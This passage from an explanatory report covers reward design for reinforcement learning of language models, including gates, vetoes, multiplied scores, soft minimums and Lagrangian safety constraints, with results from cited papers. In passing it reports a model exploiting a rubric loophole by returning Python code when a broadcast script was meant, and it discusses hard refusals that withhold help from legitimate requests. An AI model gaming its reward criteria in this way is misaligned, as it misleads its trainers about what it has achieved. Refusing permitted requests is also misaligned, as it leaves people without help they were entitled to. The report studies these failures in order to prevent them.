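This gate removes the penalties as well as the bonus from wrong answers, so a wrong answer earns zero whether it follows one search or twenty pointless ones. If the penalties are large enough to bring $a$ below about −1.37, a perfect answer earns less than zero, and so less than a wrong one. Gating a bonus is safer than gating a penalty because failing the gate then can't raise a response's reward.

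### Masks and vetoes

The gates above withhold only a secondary reward. A stricter kind of gate, often called a mask or a veto, cancels the whole reward if a response fails an essential criterion or contains a specified fault.

The mask in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* cancels the reward when a response fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. Whether a response passes a criterion depends partly on the other responses in its group, because the method first stretches the group's scores on each criterion to separate them. Suppose the pass level is 0.5 and three responses score 0.45, 0.55 and 0.95 on an essential criterion. After stretching, their scores are 0, 0.2 and 1, so the middle response fails although its original score was a pass. If the three had scored 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the new scores would be 0, 0.25 and 0.5. The best response would then count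 as a partial success and could still earn a reward, although all three original scores were below the pass level.

Whether a response passes therefore depends partly on the other responses in its group, but only for criteria that a program scores on a continuous scale, such as the similarity between two texts. The judge's scores of 0, 0.5 and 1 do not change.

The full method beat training on the final answer alone with all three sets of training data, raising average scores over 15 image-understanding benchmarks from 76.4 to 77.7, from 76.4 to 78.1 and from 77.4 to 78.2. But the method also adds the rubric, and its ablations (tests that remove one component at a time) change only how the judge and the programs score criteria. None replaces the mask with an ordinary sum, so the mask's contribution is unknown.

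*V-Rubrics* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a veto for a similar task. Some of its criteria describe pitfalls, such as reporting a chart value that isn't in the image, and a confirmed pitfall cancels the credit for the final answer and all the positive criteria. The rubric-based reward also beat an answer-only reward, by an average of 1.8 points over four test scores, but again the two setups differ in much more than the veto.

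*CARE* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests this more directly, with a method that revises the rubric during training. At each step, a judge compares the highest-scoring response with a reference answer written by GPT-4.1 and checks whether the response met any criterion by exploiting a loophole. In one example, the user wanted a script for a sports broadcast, but the rubric required only "a script", and the model returned Python code. The judge then added a criterion requiring a broadcast script, not a computer program.

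If $V$ is the set of added prohibitions and $s_k$ is 1 when a response meets criterion $k$ and 0 otherwise, the reward over $K$ criteria is

$$R = \left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} s_k\right)\prod_{j \in V} s_j$$

One violated prohibition makes the product zero. To test the veto, Li, Song and colleagues also trained a model with prohibitions that counted only as ordinary criteria in the average. These results are for Qwen2.5-7B-Base, using only the part of the method that repairs loopholes:

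| Training reward | Arena-Hard | InfoBench | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rubric | 2.0 | 81.2 | 62.8 |
| Prohibitions averaged in | 3.4 | 80.8 | 63.4 |
| Prohibitions as vetoes | 5.3 | 82.9 | 64.4 |
| Vetoes, no reference answers | 4.4 | 77.4 | 59.3 |

Arena-Hard tests open-ended answers, and the other two benchmarks test instruction following. The veto scored one to two points higher than averaging on all three. We would expect this if averaging lets a model break a prohibition and make up the lost points elsewhere.

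The last row shows how a veto can backfire. Without a reference answer, the judge often misidentified loopholes. Human reviewers agreed with 67.1 per cent of its decisions, compared with 99.1 per cent when it had the references. The model trained on these less reliable prohibitions did worse on both instruction-following tests than the model with the fixed rubric. Li, Song and colleagues warn that a veto makes a badly specified constraint more harmful, because it enforces a mistaken prohibition as strictly as a correct one.

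### Multiplying the scores

OpenAI multiplies two graded scores in the safety training it introduced with GPT-5. Earlier models learned to either comply with a request or refuse it. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) explain that this works badly for requests with both legitimate and harmful uses. The older model o3 gave full technical details for remotely igniting a pyrotechnic charge when the question looked like an engineering problem, but refused when slightly different wording made the same question sound suspicious.

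The new reward depends on the content of the answer instead of the apparent intent of the user:

$$r = h \cdot s$$

The safety score $s$ is 1 for an answer that fully complies with OpenAI's content policy, 0 for a severe or definite violation, and in between for a minor or borderline violation. The helpfulness score $h$ also runs from 0 to 1, and an answer can earn it by doing what the user asked or by explaining a refusal and offering safe alternatives.

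Suppose a detailed answer to a dangerous question scores 1.0 on helpfulness and 0 on safety, a bare refusal scores 0.1 and 1.0, and an answer with general safety guidance scores 0.6 and 1.0. If a response must be safe to earn any reward, the three earn 0, 0.1 and 0.6, so training favors the most useful safe answer. A weighted sum with equal weights would give 0.5, 0.55 and 0.8. The ranking is the same, but the dangerous answer earns almost as much as the refusal.

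When scores are multiplied, a high score can still make up for a low one unless the low one is zero. A detailed answer with a safety score of 0.7 would earn 0.7 and beat the safe guidance. Doubling one score makes up for halving the other, whereas in a sum a fixed gain makes up for a fixed loss. In the group of four used earlier, the answer scoring 0.9 on accuracy and 0.3 on safety gets a reward of 0.27, and the answer scoring 0.6 on both gets 0.36. If the other two score 0.2 on both, GRPO gives the first answer an advantage of about +0.66 and the second about +1.29. Training therefore reinforces the balanced answer more, but it also reinforces the unsafe one, which a gate at 0.5 would discourage. OpenAI's version therefore depends on the safety model giving clear violations a score very close to zero.

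Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues compared the old and new training by using each to train a version of a model similar to o4-mini, then testing both versions on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. The new version gave safer answers to requests with both good and bad uses, and was about as safe as the old one on clearly harmless and clearly malicious requests. Overall, they report that the new training made answers more helpful and the remaining safety failures less severe. The new training also used new example answers before reinforcement learning, so the comparison supports the whole approach but can't show whether multiplying works better than a gate.

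Meta had used a switch for Llama 2, an open model it released in 2023. It trained separate reward models for safety and helpfulness and used only one of the two scores for each response:

$$R = \begin{cases} R_{\text{safety}} & \text{if the prompt is safety-related or } R_{\text{safety}} < 0.15 \\ R_{\text{help}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The rule ignores helpfulness when the safety score is below 0.15, so helpfulness can't offset a failing score. Unlike a gate, the rule still ranks failing responses, so one that scores 0.12 on safety earns more than one that scores 0.02. But it has two weaknesses that the product avoids. On safety-related prompts, a bare refusal earns as much as an equally safe refusal that offers useful alternatives. On other prompts, a response that fails with a safety score of 0.14 earns 0.14, which is more than the 0.05 earned by a perfectly safe response with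 a helpfulness score of 0.05.

Products also appear in training that limits length. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, multiply the task score $R$ by a factor $S$ that falls as the response gets longer:

$$\hat R = R \cdot S, \qquad S = \frac{1}{1 + \alpha\,\ell/\bar\ell}$$

Here $\ell$ is the response's length, $\bar\ell$ is the average length in its group and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. If $\alpha$ is 1, halving an average-length response while holding the group's average fixed raises $S$ from 0.50 to 0.67. This adds 0.17 to the reward if the task score is 1, 0.03 if it is 0.2 and nothing if it is 0. With an additive penalty, the reward would rise by the same amount in all three cases.

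The difference carries over to GRPO's advantages. With bars for group averages and $\lambda$ for the weight on length, the two rules give

$$\text{sum: } (R - \bar R) + \lambda\,(S - \bar S)$$

$$\text{product: } \bar S\,(R - \bar R) + R\,(S - \bar S) - \operatorname{cov}(R, S)$$

before GRPO divides by the spread. The covariance is the same for every response in the group. In the sum, being shorter than average always counts with weight $\lambda$, but in the product it counts in proportion to the response's own task score. When Li, Lou and colleagues tried both, the additive version cut length quickly and damaged task performance at every $\lambda$ they tested, while performance kept improving with the product.

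Another approach applies the length penalty only to correct answers, which is a gate. Li, Lou and colleagues point out that this needs a score with a clear pass and fail. A reward model's score has no value that means "correct", so they argue that such gates don't carry over to open-ended tasks. They also compared the methods on mathematics:

| Training method | AIME accuracy (%) | AIME tokens | MATH-500 accuracy (%) | MATH-500 tokens |
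|---|---|---|---|---|
| No length control | 41.0 | 12,885 | 87.2 | 5,788 |
| Gated penalty, weight 0.01 | 41.4 | 9,544 | 76.0 | 1,349 |
| Gated penalty, weight 0.2 | 41.3 | 10,412 | 60.5 | 1,265 |
| Product | 44.0 | 8,760 | 88.7 | 2,405 |

The gated penalty did badly on the easier test even at a weight of 0.01. This is probably because the model often solves easy problems in all its attempts, so only length varies within the group, and GRPO's normalisation gives length full influence whatever its weight. But the product also ranks an all-correct group by length alone, so multiplying can't be the whole reason accuracy held up. Li, Lou and colleagues also calibrate $\alpha$ so that the penalty doesn't make training discourage a typical good response.

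### When every response fails

If every response in a group fails a strict gate, all the rewards and advantages are zero, so the model learns nothing from that group. If each response passes with probability $p$, the chance that none of $G$ responses passes is $(1-p)^G$. For groups of eight:

| Chance that a response passes | Groups in which none passes |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.4% |
| 20% | 17% |
| 5% | 66% |
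| 1% | 92% |

The chance that a response passes falls quickly as requirements are added. A model that meets each requirement 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others, meets all ten of a set only 11 per cent of the time. If it generates responses in groups of eight, about 40 per cent of groups contain no passing response. With twenty requirements, 91 per cent of groups contain none. Real requirements are often correlated, so the problem is usually less severe than this, but a long rubric that rewards only responses meeting every requirement can still waste most of what the model generates.

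With a weighted sum, the model would learn something from those groups, because a response that meets nine of ten requirements earns more than one that meets none. Learning from partial successes helps only when they lead towards full ones. In the mathematics runs where accuracy collapsed, the model still learned to write short, well-formatted responses from groups with no correct answer. With a gate on correctness, it would have learned nothing from those groups, which would have been better.

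The simplest remedy is to start from a model that already passes some of the time. If the chance of passing rises from 1 to 20 per cent, the share of groups with at least one passing response rises from 8 to 83 per cent. OpenAI's method first trains the model on examples of three kinds of answer: a direct answer, a safe partial answer, and a refusal that suggests alternatives. Some of the model's responses should therefore already be both safe and helpful when reinforcement learning starts.

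Developers can also choose which prompts to train on. Tian and colleagues sampled eight responses to each candidate prompt and used the success rate to build a mixture of 36 per cent hard, 50 per cent medium and 14 per cent simple examples. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* keeps only prompts on which at least one of eight responses earns no credit on an essential criterion. In one dataset, this lowered the untrained model's average rubric score from 0.82 to 0.42. The filter removes prompts the model always passes, but it can keep prompts the model never passes, which cause the loss of signal.

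Partial credit is another remedy. A developer could replace the on-off switch with a ramp that rises from 0 to 1 as a score approaches its threshold:

$$R = \left(\sum_i w_i r_i\right)\prod_i \min\!\left(1, \frac{r_i}{\tau_i}\right)$$

With equal weights and a threshold of 0.5 on both objectives, the accurate but unsafe answer from the group of four earns 0.36 instead of 0, and the balanced answer still earns 0.6. Failing responses can now earn different rewards, so the model can learn from a group in which none passes. But the unsafe answer's advantage rises from −0.58 to +0.43, so training reinforces it again. A gentler gate preserves more of the differences between failing responses by letting a high score on one objective make up for more of a low score on the other.

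The strictness of a gate must be determined partly by experiment. In the medical experiments reported in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, graded credit for each group of criteria did about as well as all-or-nothing credit. A threshold can also start low and rise as the model improves, so that some responses pass at every stage.

### When one criterion depends on another

Some criteria should count only if another criterion is met. Citing evidence is worth little if the facts are wrong, and a response should lose points for omitting a medical disclaimer only if it gives medical advice. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a weighted sum counts such criteria even when the other criterion isn't met. Its method, GEAR, records these dependencies and gives a criterion less credit when its prerequisites are less likely to be met.

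Each rubric gets its own map of dependencies before training. The judge then gives each criterion $i$ a score $p_i$ from 0 to 1, which GEAR treats as the probability that the criterion holds. Starting from the criteria with no prerequisites, it calculates an adjusted probability

$$q_i = p_i \prod_{j} \big[\,q_j + (1 - q_j)\,\lambda_{ji}\,\big]$$

where $j$ runs over the prerequisites of $i$. The factor $\lambda_{ji}$ is the share of credit that survives if prerequisite $j$ fails. It is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one and 0 for a condition that decides whether the criterion applies at all. The reward is the weighted sum of the $q_i$, divided by the total of the positive weights. If every $\lambda$ equals 1, this is an ordinary weighted sum. If $\lambda$ is 0 and the judgements on prerequisites are yes or no, it is a strict gate.

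Suppose the judge gives a response 0.9 for its use of evidence and 0.6 for factual accuracy, which is a strong prerequisite for the evidence score. GEAR lowers the evidence score to $0.9 \times (0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.2) = 0.61$. If the judge had given 0.4 for accuracy, the result would be 0.47. A strict gate at 0.5 would give 0.9 in the first case and 0 in the second, although a judge could easily give either accuracy score to the same response.

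Lv and colleagues trained two models with GRPO, changing only the rule for combining the scores. The figures are averages over three benchmarks, in medicine, writing and law, and over three training runs:

| Rule | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| Strict gating | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| GEAR | 72.6 | 73.9 |

Strict gating did worse than the sum on every benchmark with both models. Lv and colleagues repeated the evaluation with each benchmark's own scoring method and found the same order.

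They attribute this to noisy judgements, because a strict gate removes valid credit whenever the judge wrongly marks a prerequisite as unmet. In a check on 300 human-labelled cases, strict gating preserved 23 per cent of the credit when the prerequisite was really met, and GEAR preserved 65 per cent. When the prerequisite wasn't met, undeserved credit or penalty averaged 0.082 of the total available with the sum and 0.010 with GEAR.

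GEAR needs the right dependencies to improve on the ordinary sum. On the medical benchmark, the full method scored 62.9 and the sum scored 56.7, but GEAR with randomly rearranged dependencies scored slightly lower, at 55.8. Lv and colleagues also got a little over half of GEAR's improvement without a new formula, by writing the conditions into the text of the criteria and keeping the ordinary sum. This raised the average over both models from 66.5 to 70.2, compared with 73.3 for GEAR. A developer who can rewrite the rubric could try this first.

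*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found that all-or-nothing groups beat the sum, which seems to conflict with these results, but it tested a different rule. In its medical rubrics, a response that missed a criterion lost credit only for that criterion's group. Under the strict version of GEAR's rule, failing one prerequisite removes the credit for everything that depends on it, which can be a great deal when the chain of dependencies is long. Neither experiment tests a mask that cancels the whole reward when a response fails one of a few essential requirements. Together, they suggest that a strict gate suits a few requirements that a judge can check reliably better than it suits every link in a long rubric.

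### The soft minimum

Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra (2026), in *RVPO*, apply a soft minimum, which needs no threshold, to GDPO's normalised scores. If $z_j$ is a response's normalised score on objective $j$ and there are $M$ objectives, its advantage is

$$A = -\frac{1}{k}\ln\!\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} e^{-k z_j}\right)$$

As $k$ approaches 0, $A$ approaches the average of the response's scores $z_j$ across objectives, which is GDPO with equal weights. As $k$ grows without limit, $A$ approaches the lowest $z_j$. When $k$ is small, $A$ is roughly the average minus $k/2$ times the variance of the scores, so if two responses have the same average, the one with more uneven scores gets a lower $A$.

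In the group of four, GDPO gives the unsafe answer an average of 0.64 and the balanced one 1.05. With $k = 2$ the values are 0.17 and 0.73, and with the plain minimum they are −0.15 and 0.42. The gap between the answers grows in relative terms, but the unsafe answer stays above the group's average in all three cases because the other two responses are even worse. The rule compares responses with one another and doesn't measure whether any of them is safe enough.

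The formula also treats rare failures and rare successes differently. Suppose there are five objectives and 16 responses, and one response is exactly average on four of the objectives. If it is the only response to fail the fifth, its normalised score there is −3.87, and with $k = 2$ its advantage is about −3.07. If it is the only one to pass, its score is +3.87 but its advantage is only about +0.11. A plain average would give advantages of −0.77 and +0.77 in the two cases. The soft minimum therefore strongly discourages an unusual failure but only weakly reinforces the first response that succeeds at something hard, which is a milder form of the gate's problem.

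Montero and colleagues, who work at Apple, tested their method on medical questions with rubrics of 5 to 17 criteria, treating each criterion as a separate objective. They trained for 300 steps with five random seeds per method and measured the models on HealthBench every 50 steps. They raised $k$ steadily from 0.5 to 2 during training. Scores run up to 1, and "best" is the highest score that each run reached at any of the six checks:

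| Training rule | 3B, best | 7B, best | 14B, best | 14B, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum with GRPO | 0.179 | 0.213 | 0.232 | 0.039 |
| Single rating of the whole rubric | 0.167 | 0.196 | 0.242 | 0.143 |
| GDPO | 0.178 | 0.192 | 0.207 | 0.042 |
| Plain minimum | 0.180 | 0.190 | 0.243 | 0.157 |
| Soft minimum | 0.180 | 0.214 | 0.254 | 0.217 |

For the model with 14 billion parameters, the soft minimum reached 0.254 and GDPO 0.207. The soft minimum had a smaller lead over other rules. A single rating and the plain minimum both came within about 0.01 of it, less than its standard deviation of 0.017 between runs. At their best, the smaller models scored almost the same with the soft minimum as with the weighted sum. The benefit was clearer at the end of training. Every method's score had dropped by then, and the soft minimum's had dropped the least at 14 billion parameters.

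GDPO may also have scored lower than it could have because its rubric weights had no effect. Montero and colleagues multiplied each yes-or-no score by its weight before normalising it, which cancelled the weight. In a single run with the 7-billion-parameter model, applying the weights after normalisation raised GDPO's best score from 0.198 to 0.213 and its final score from 0.026 to 0.213. In a comparable run, the soft minimum without effective weights had a best score of 0.230 and a final score of 0.204. One run per setting is weak evidence, but it suggests that restoring the weights can prevent much of the late decline without a soft minimum.

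The same experiments are the best available test of gradual tightening, and they are inconclusive. In single runs with the 7-billion-parameter model, raising $k$ from 0.5 to 2 gave a final score of 0.204, compared with 0.095 for a constant 0.5 and 0.083 for a constant 2. But raising it from 1 to 2 gave a score of zero. When Montero and colleagues repeated their chosen schedule, 0.5 to 2, with five seeds, the final score averaged 0.152, so the original run was lucky. They say the best $k$ depends on the number of objectives, the size of the group and how much the objectives conflict.

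The choice of rule made little difference on tool calling, which had only two objectives, correct calls and correct format. The smaller of two models averaged 71.9 per cent with both the soft minimum and GDPO, and 70.4 with GRPO. The larger model averaged 80.4 per cent with the soft minimum, 80.7 with GDPO and 80.3 with GRPO. Training with the soft minimum did teach the format faster. A model can meet both objectives together here, so none of the rules led to sacrificing one for the other for long.

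Favouring the lowest score can give an unreliable score more influence, because random errors often make it the lowest. Montero and colleagues tested this by flipping half of the judge's verdicts on one criterion at random, so that the verdicts carried no information. Under GDPO, that criterion's influence stays at an equal share by design. Its influence rose from 1.01 to 1.19 times an equal share under the soft minimum, and from 0.92 to 2.10 times under the plain minimum. An intermediate $k$ therefore limited the increase but did not prevent it.

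HealthBench scores changed by at most 0.008 in these tests, so the extra influence did no measurable harm. But the errors were random and independent of what the model wrote, and the tests used only the 3-billion-parameter model. A judge that consistently misjudges one style of answer would be more dangerous, because the model could learn to write in that style.

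## How does training hold an objective at a required level on average?

Gates, products and soft minimums all combine the scores within each response. A constraint instead limits a quantity averaged over the policy's responses, such as the failure rate, and training enforces the limit by adjusting a multiplier on that quantity. A failing response can still earn reward, so a group of failing responses doesn't all get zero reward, as it would with a gate.

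### A weight that moves during training

Let $J_R(\pi)$ be the policy's average reward on the main objective, $J_k(\pi)$ its average cost on objective $k$, and $d_k$ the limit on that cost. The problem is

$$\max_\pi\ J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_k(\pi) \le d_k \ \text{ for every } k$$

If a response scores 1 when it fails a safety check and 0 when it passes, the average score is the failure rate. A limit of 0.01 on that average allows at most 1 per cent of responses to fail.

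Training replaces the limits with prices. Each constraint gets a multiplier $\lambda_k \ge 0$, and the combined quantity, called the Lagrangian, is

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \sum_k \lambda_k \big(J_k(\pi) - d_k\big)$$

The policy changes to raise $L$, while the multipliers change to lower it. The slope of $L$ with respect to $\lambda_k$ is $-(J_k - d_k)$, so a step of size $\alpha$ downhill gives

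$$\lambda_k \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda_k + \alpha\,(J_k - d_k)\big)$$

Suppose the limit is 1 per cent, the multiplier starts at 1.00 and $\alpha$ is 10. Training might then go as follows:

| Step | Failure rate | Difference from the limit | New multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | +4.0 points | 1.40 |
| 2 | 3.0% | +2.0 points | 1.60 |
| 3 | 1.5% | +0.5 points | 1.65 |
| 4 | 0.6% | −0.4 points | 1.61 |
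| 5 | 0.4% | −0.6 points | 1.55 |
| 6 | 0.8% | −0.2 points | 1.53 |
| 7 | 1.1% | +0.1 points | 1.54 |

At each step, the policy trains on an ordinary weighted sum, $r - \lambda c$, with the current value of $\lambda$. This reward omits the limit $d$ because $\lambda d$ is the same for every response. The limit affects training only by changing $\lambda$.

High scores can therefore still make up for low ones. For example, at the starting multiplier, an unsafe answer with a helpfulness score of 2.5 gets a reward of 1.5, which is more than a safe answer with a helpfulness score of 1.2 gets. After the first update, the unsafe answer's reward falls to 1.1, which is less than the safe answer's. An unsafe answer with a helpfulness score of 3.0 would get a higher reward than the safe one at every multiplier in the table. But if the policy often gave such answers, the failure rate would stay above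 1 per cent, and the multiplier would keep rising until the safe answer got the higher reward.

The advantage over a fixed weight is that the developer chooses the level and training searches for the weight.

### Safe RLHF

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) brought the method to language models. It first states the goal as a requirement that every response be safe, then replaces that requirement with a limit on average cost, because reinforcement learning has no straightforward way to guarantee safety for every possible response.

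A limit only makes sense if the cost has a meaningful zero, which an ordinary reward model lacks. Dai and colleagues had annotators compare responses and label each one harmful or harmless, using 14 categories of harm. They trained the cost model on both kinds of judgement, so it ranks responses by harm and tends to score harmful ones above zero and harmless ones below.

Their update works on the logarithm of the multiplier, which keeps it positive. If $\bar C$ is a running average of recent costs and $\tau$ is the limit,

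$$\ln \lambda \leftarrow \ln \lambda + \alpha\,\lambda\,(\bar C - \tau)$$

In the second and third of Safe RLHF's three training rounds, the limit was −3 and $\alpha$ was 0.04. Starting from a multiplier of 1, an average cost of −1 would raise it to about 1.08, and an average cost of −5 would lower it to about 0.92. Safe RLHF also divides the policy's update by $1+\lambda$, so that a rising multiplier shifts weight from helpfulness to safety without making the whole update larger. At $\lambda = 1$ helpfulness and safety have equal weight, and at $\lambda = 4$ safety has 80 per cent. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) describes Safe RLHF as treating $r - \lambda c$ as a new reward, and notes the expense of training three models: the reward model, the cost model and the policy.

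Over the three rounds, the share of responses that annotators judged harmful fell from 53.08 to 2.45 per cent, and human judges and GPT-4 both rated the final model as more helpful than the original. These gains can't all be attributed to the multiplier, because each round also used new annotations and newly trained reward and cost models, and in the later rounds the researchers added prompts from their own attacks on the model.

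A comparison with fixed weights isolates the multiplier's effect better. Dai and colleagues trained models on $r - \nu c$ with seven values of $\nu$ from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high weights improved one objective but worsened the other, and even the moderate weights, 1 and 2, gave smaller improvements than Safe RLHF, as judged by GPT-4. But they tried no weights between 2 and 5, and they didn't test a fixed weight equal to the multiplier's final value. The multiplier saved them from searching for a weight, but a well-chosen fixed weight might have done as well.

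### Settling on a solution instead of circling it

A multiplier adds up past violations, so it reacts late. In the table above, it was still rising at step 3, when the failure rate had fallen almost to the limit, and it was at its highest when the rate dropped below it. The policy then became more cautious than necessary, the multiplier fell, and the failure rate rose again. These swings shrank in the example, but in general they can persist or grow.

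Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, explain this with a simpler problem. In its smallest version, one variable $x$ changes to raise the product $xy$ while another variable $y$ changes to lower it, as the policy and the multiplier do with $L$. The solution is $x = y = 0$, and the usual updates are

$$x \leftarrow x + \alpha y, \qquad y \leftarrow y - \alpha x$$

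with both new values computed from the old ones. From (1, 0) with $\alpha = 0.5$, the next points are (1, −0.5), (0.75, −1) and (0.25, −1.38). They circle the solution and move further away, because each step multiplies the distance by $\sqrt{1+\alpha^2}$, or about 1.12. After eight steps the distance has grown from 1 to 2.44. Smaller steps slow the spiral but don't reverse it.

The standard guarantees for constrained problems of this kind cover only the average of all the policies that training produces. Developers deploy the last policy, which may be at any point on the circle.

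An optimistic update anticipates the next change. If $g_t$ is the current slope, it uses

$$2g_t - g_{t-1}$$

instead of $g_t$ alone, as if the latest change in the slope were about to repeat. In the $xy$ problem, applying this to both variables brings the distance down to 0.40 after eight steps. In the safety example, failures exceeded the limit by 4 points and then by 2, so the corrected excess at step 2 is $2 \times 2 - 4 = 0$, and the multiplier stops rising while the failure rate is still 3 per cent.

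Li, Ju and Shroff proved that the final policy and multipliers of an optimistic method converge to the solution, and that a bound on their distance from it shrinks by a constant factor at each step. The proof assumes that some policy meets every limit with room to spare, that scores are bounded, and that the reference model gives every response at least some minimum probability. For a neural network, the policy is guaranteed only to come within some distance of the solution, which depends on the errors in estimating each update.

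They also tested the practical version, which corrects only the multiplier's update, on Alpaca-7B with the Safe RLHF reward and cost models. The optimistic run met the safety requirement and kept a competitive reward, while the standard run ended with worse safety. But they chose large steps to make the standard method unstable. Their multiplier step size was 0.5, compared with 0.01 to 0.04 in Safe RLHF, and the policy's learning rate was about five times as high. The experiment is good evidence that the correction helps when settings are poorly chosen, but it doesn't show that the standard method circles at the settings developers normally use.

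### Multipliers under GRPO

Girgis and colleagues adapted the method to GRPO, which adds another difficulty. They use multipliers that share a fixed total with the weight on the main reward:

$$\lambda_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_R} + \sum_j e^{z_j}}, \qquad \lambda_R = 1 - \sum_k \lambda_k$$

Training raises $z_k$ while the policy violates constraint $k$. The constraint can therefore receive almost all the weight if necessary, which lowers the weights on everything else.

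The simplest approach is to add the weighted scores and then normalise the total within each group. As with fixed weights, each score's influence then depends on its spread and the spread of the total, as well as on its multiplier. Changing one multiplier changes the spread of the total, which also alters the influence of the main reward and every other constraint. Girgis and colleagues derive the extra terms this adds to the policy's update, and remove them by normalising each score separately before applying the multipliers.

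Suppose a constraint is far below its required level and its multiplier has risen to 0.98, leaving a weight of 0.02 for the main reward. In a group where every response meets the constraint, only the main reward varies. If the scores are added before normalisation, normalisation gives the main reward full influence, as if its weight were 1. If they are normalised separately, its influence stays at 0.02. Adding first can therefore cancel the multiplier's effect in groups where training should give the main reward little weight.

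Girgis and colleagues observed this kind of failure in a driving experiment. When the scores were added before normalisation, the multiplier for staying on the drivable area rose almost to its maximum, but compliance still fell short of its target and the car's progress along the route kept improving. When the scores were normalised separately, compliance improved within about 1,000 steps, and progress declined as its weight fell. At about 2,500 steps, staying on the road was no longer the main problem, but collisions had increased and the collision multiplier rose sharply.

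On the grid with lava, adding the scores before normalising them had the opposite effect and made the agent too cautious. The limits allowed it to step on lava or run its battery low 1 per cent of the time, but both rates dropped almost to zero early in training, although the multipliers were small. When the scores were normalised separately, the rates rose towards their limits, and learning was more consistent across five runs. An agent that never uses its allowance may take longer routes or fail to reach the goal.

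Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that separate normalisation doesn't reproduce the original Lagrangian exactly. If one response in a group of eight fails, its normalised cost is 2.65, but if four fail, each has a normalised cost of 1. A failure therefore receives a larger penalty when it is rare in its group, whatever the multiplier.

### A driving benchmark

For the driving experiment, Girgis and colleagues used a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters that they had first trained to imitate human driving. They tested it on the difficult part of NAVSIM-v2, a benchmark that scores planned routes from 0 to 1. A serious fault, such as leaving the drivable area or causing a collision, sets the scene's score to zero. The benchmark's first stage uses real driving scenes, and the second uses synthetic scenes in which the car often has to correct its position.

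The constraints required the car to avoid causing collisions, stay on the drivable area and drive in the right direction, each with a target of 99 per cent. The main reward was an average of the remaining qualities, including progress and comfort. Drivable-area compliance and progress are from the first stage:

| Training method | Drivable area | Progress | Score, stage 1 | Score, stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
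| Starting model | 0.789 | 0.836 | 0.651 | 0.444 |
| Equal-weight sum | 0.625 | 0.968 | 0.445 | 0.347 |
| Equal weights, normalised separately | 0.661 | 0.954 | 0.490 | 0.370 |
| Tuned weights, normalised separately | 0.765 | 0.890 | 0.623 | 0.385 |
| Benchmark score as the reward | 0.800 | 0.944 | 0.612 | 0.381 |
| Constraints, added first | 0.887 | 0.868 | 0.743 | 0.436 |
| Constraints, normalised separately | 0.928 | 0.796 | 0.774 | 0.516 |
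| Constraints with PPO | 0.891 | 0.721 | 0.737 | 0.536 |

The equal-weight sum made the car faster and much more likely to leave the road. The tuned weights were based on the starting model's weaknesses and gave 80 per cent of the total weight to staying in the drivable area, but the model still scored lower than before training. All three constrained methods improved on the starting model in the first stage. This is strong evidence that these constraints worked better than the fixed weights tested, but Girgis and colleagues tried only two sets of weights. A sum that used the multipliers' final values as its weights would have been a harder baseline to beat.

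Using the benchmark score as the reward lowered that score from 0.651 to 0.612. Girgis and colleagues attribute the drop to the reward's hard gate, which removes the training signal when a route fails any requirement. But a weak signal explains slow improvement better than a decline, so differences between the training scenes and the harder test scenes may also have contributed.

The second stage was less favourable to constrained GRPO. With separate normalisation it scored 0.516, while PPO-Lagrangian, which enforces the same kind of constraint with PPO, scored 0.536. PPO-Lagrangian caused fewer collisions in both stages but made less progress, and it needs PPO's second network. When the scores were added before normalisation, constrained GRPO scored slightly lower than the starting model.

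None of the constrained models reached 99 per cent on the drivable area. The best reached 92.8 per cent in the first stage and 83.0 per cent in the second, and its progress fell from 0.836 to 0.796. The threshold therefore set a target for training but didn't guarantee the result. A multiplier can increase the weight on a requirement, but it can't ensure that the model learns to meet it. It also responds only to failures measured in training, and new scenes may be harder.

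Even when the scenes don't change, a policy may appear to meet a threshold in a finite sample when it actually falls short. *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2025) therefore applies each threshold to a cautious lower estimate of performance. Its thresholds are also easier to interpret than raw scores, because each sets how often the policy's responses should win comparisons on one objective.

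### Shorter solutions without more mistakes

In their experiment on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Girgis and colleagues made short solutions the main reward and put correctness, format and whole-number answers under constraints. Correctness still matters most, and the constraint on it keeps the model from shortening its solutions by giving up on the problem.

The table compares their method with GDPO, which uses fixed weights. Each cell gives the percentage of correct answers, followed by the average length in tokens:

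| Training method | 1.5B model | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPO | 62.9 (297) | 77.0 (330) | 76.8 (127) |
| Constraints, added first | 64.0 (247) | 75.1 (335) | 73.1 (120) |
| Constraints, normalised separately | 71.2 (293) | 80.2 (350) | 88.7 (257) |
| Constraints with PPO | 60.4 (347) | 64.2 (753) | 89.1 (328) |

With separate normalisation, constraints gave more correct answers than GDPO at every model size, and solutions of similar length at the two smaller sizes. Adding the scores before normalising removed most or all of this advantage. At 7 billion parameters, adding them first produced the shortest solutions and the most mistakes, even though correctness was nominally constrained. PPO did slightly better at that size but much worse at the other two.

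The researchers want correctness to keep improving even after it reaches a threshold. A target higher than the model can reach is never met, so the multiplier keeps rising. Training then prioritizes correctness over brevity, which gets whatever weight remains.

### Unsafe responses behind a safe average

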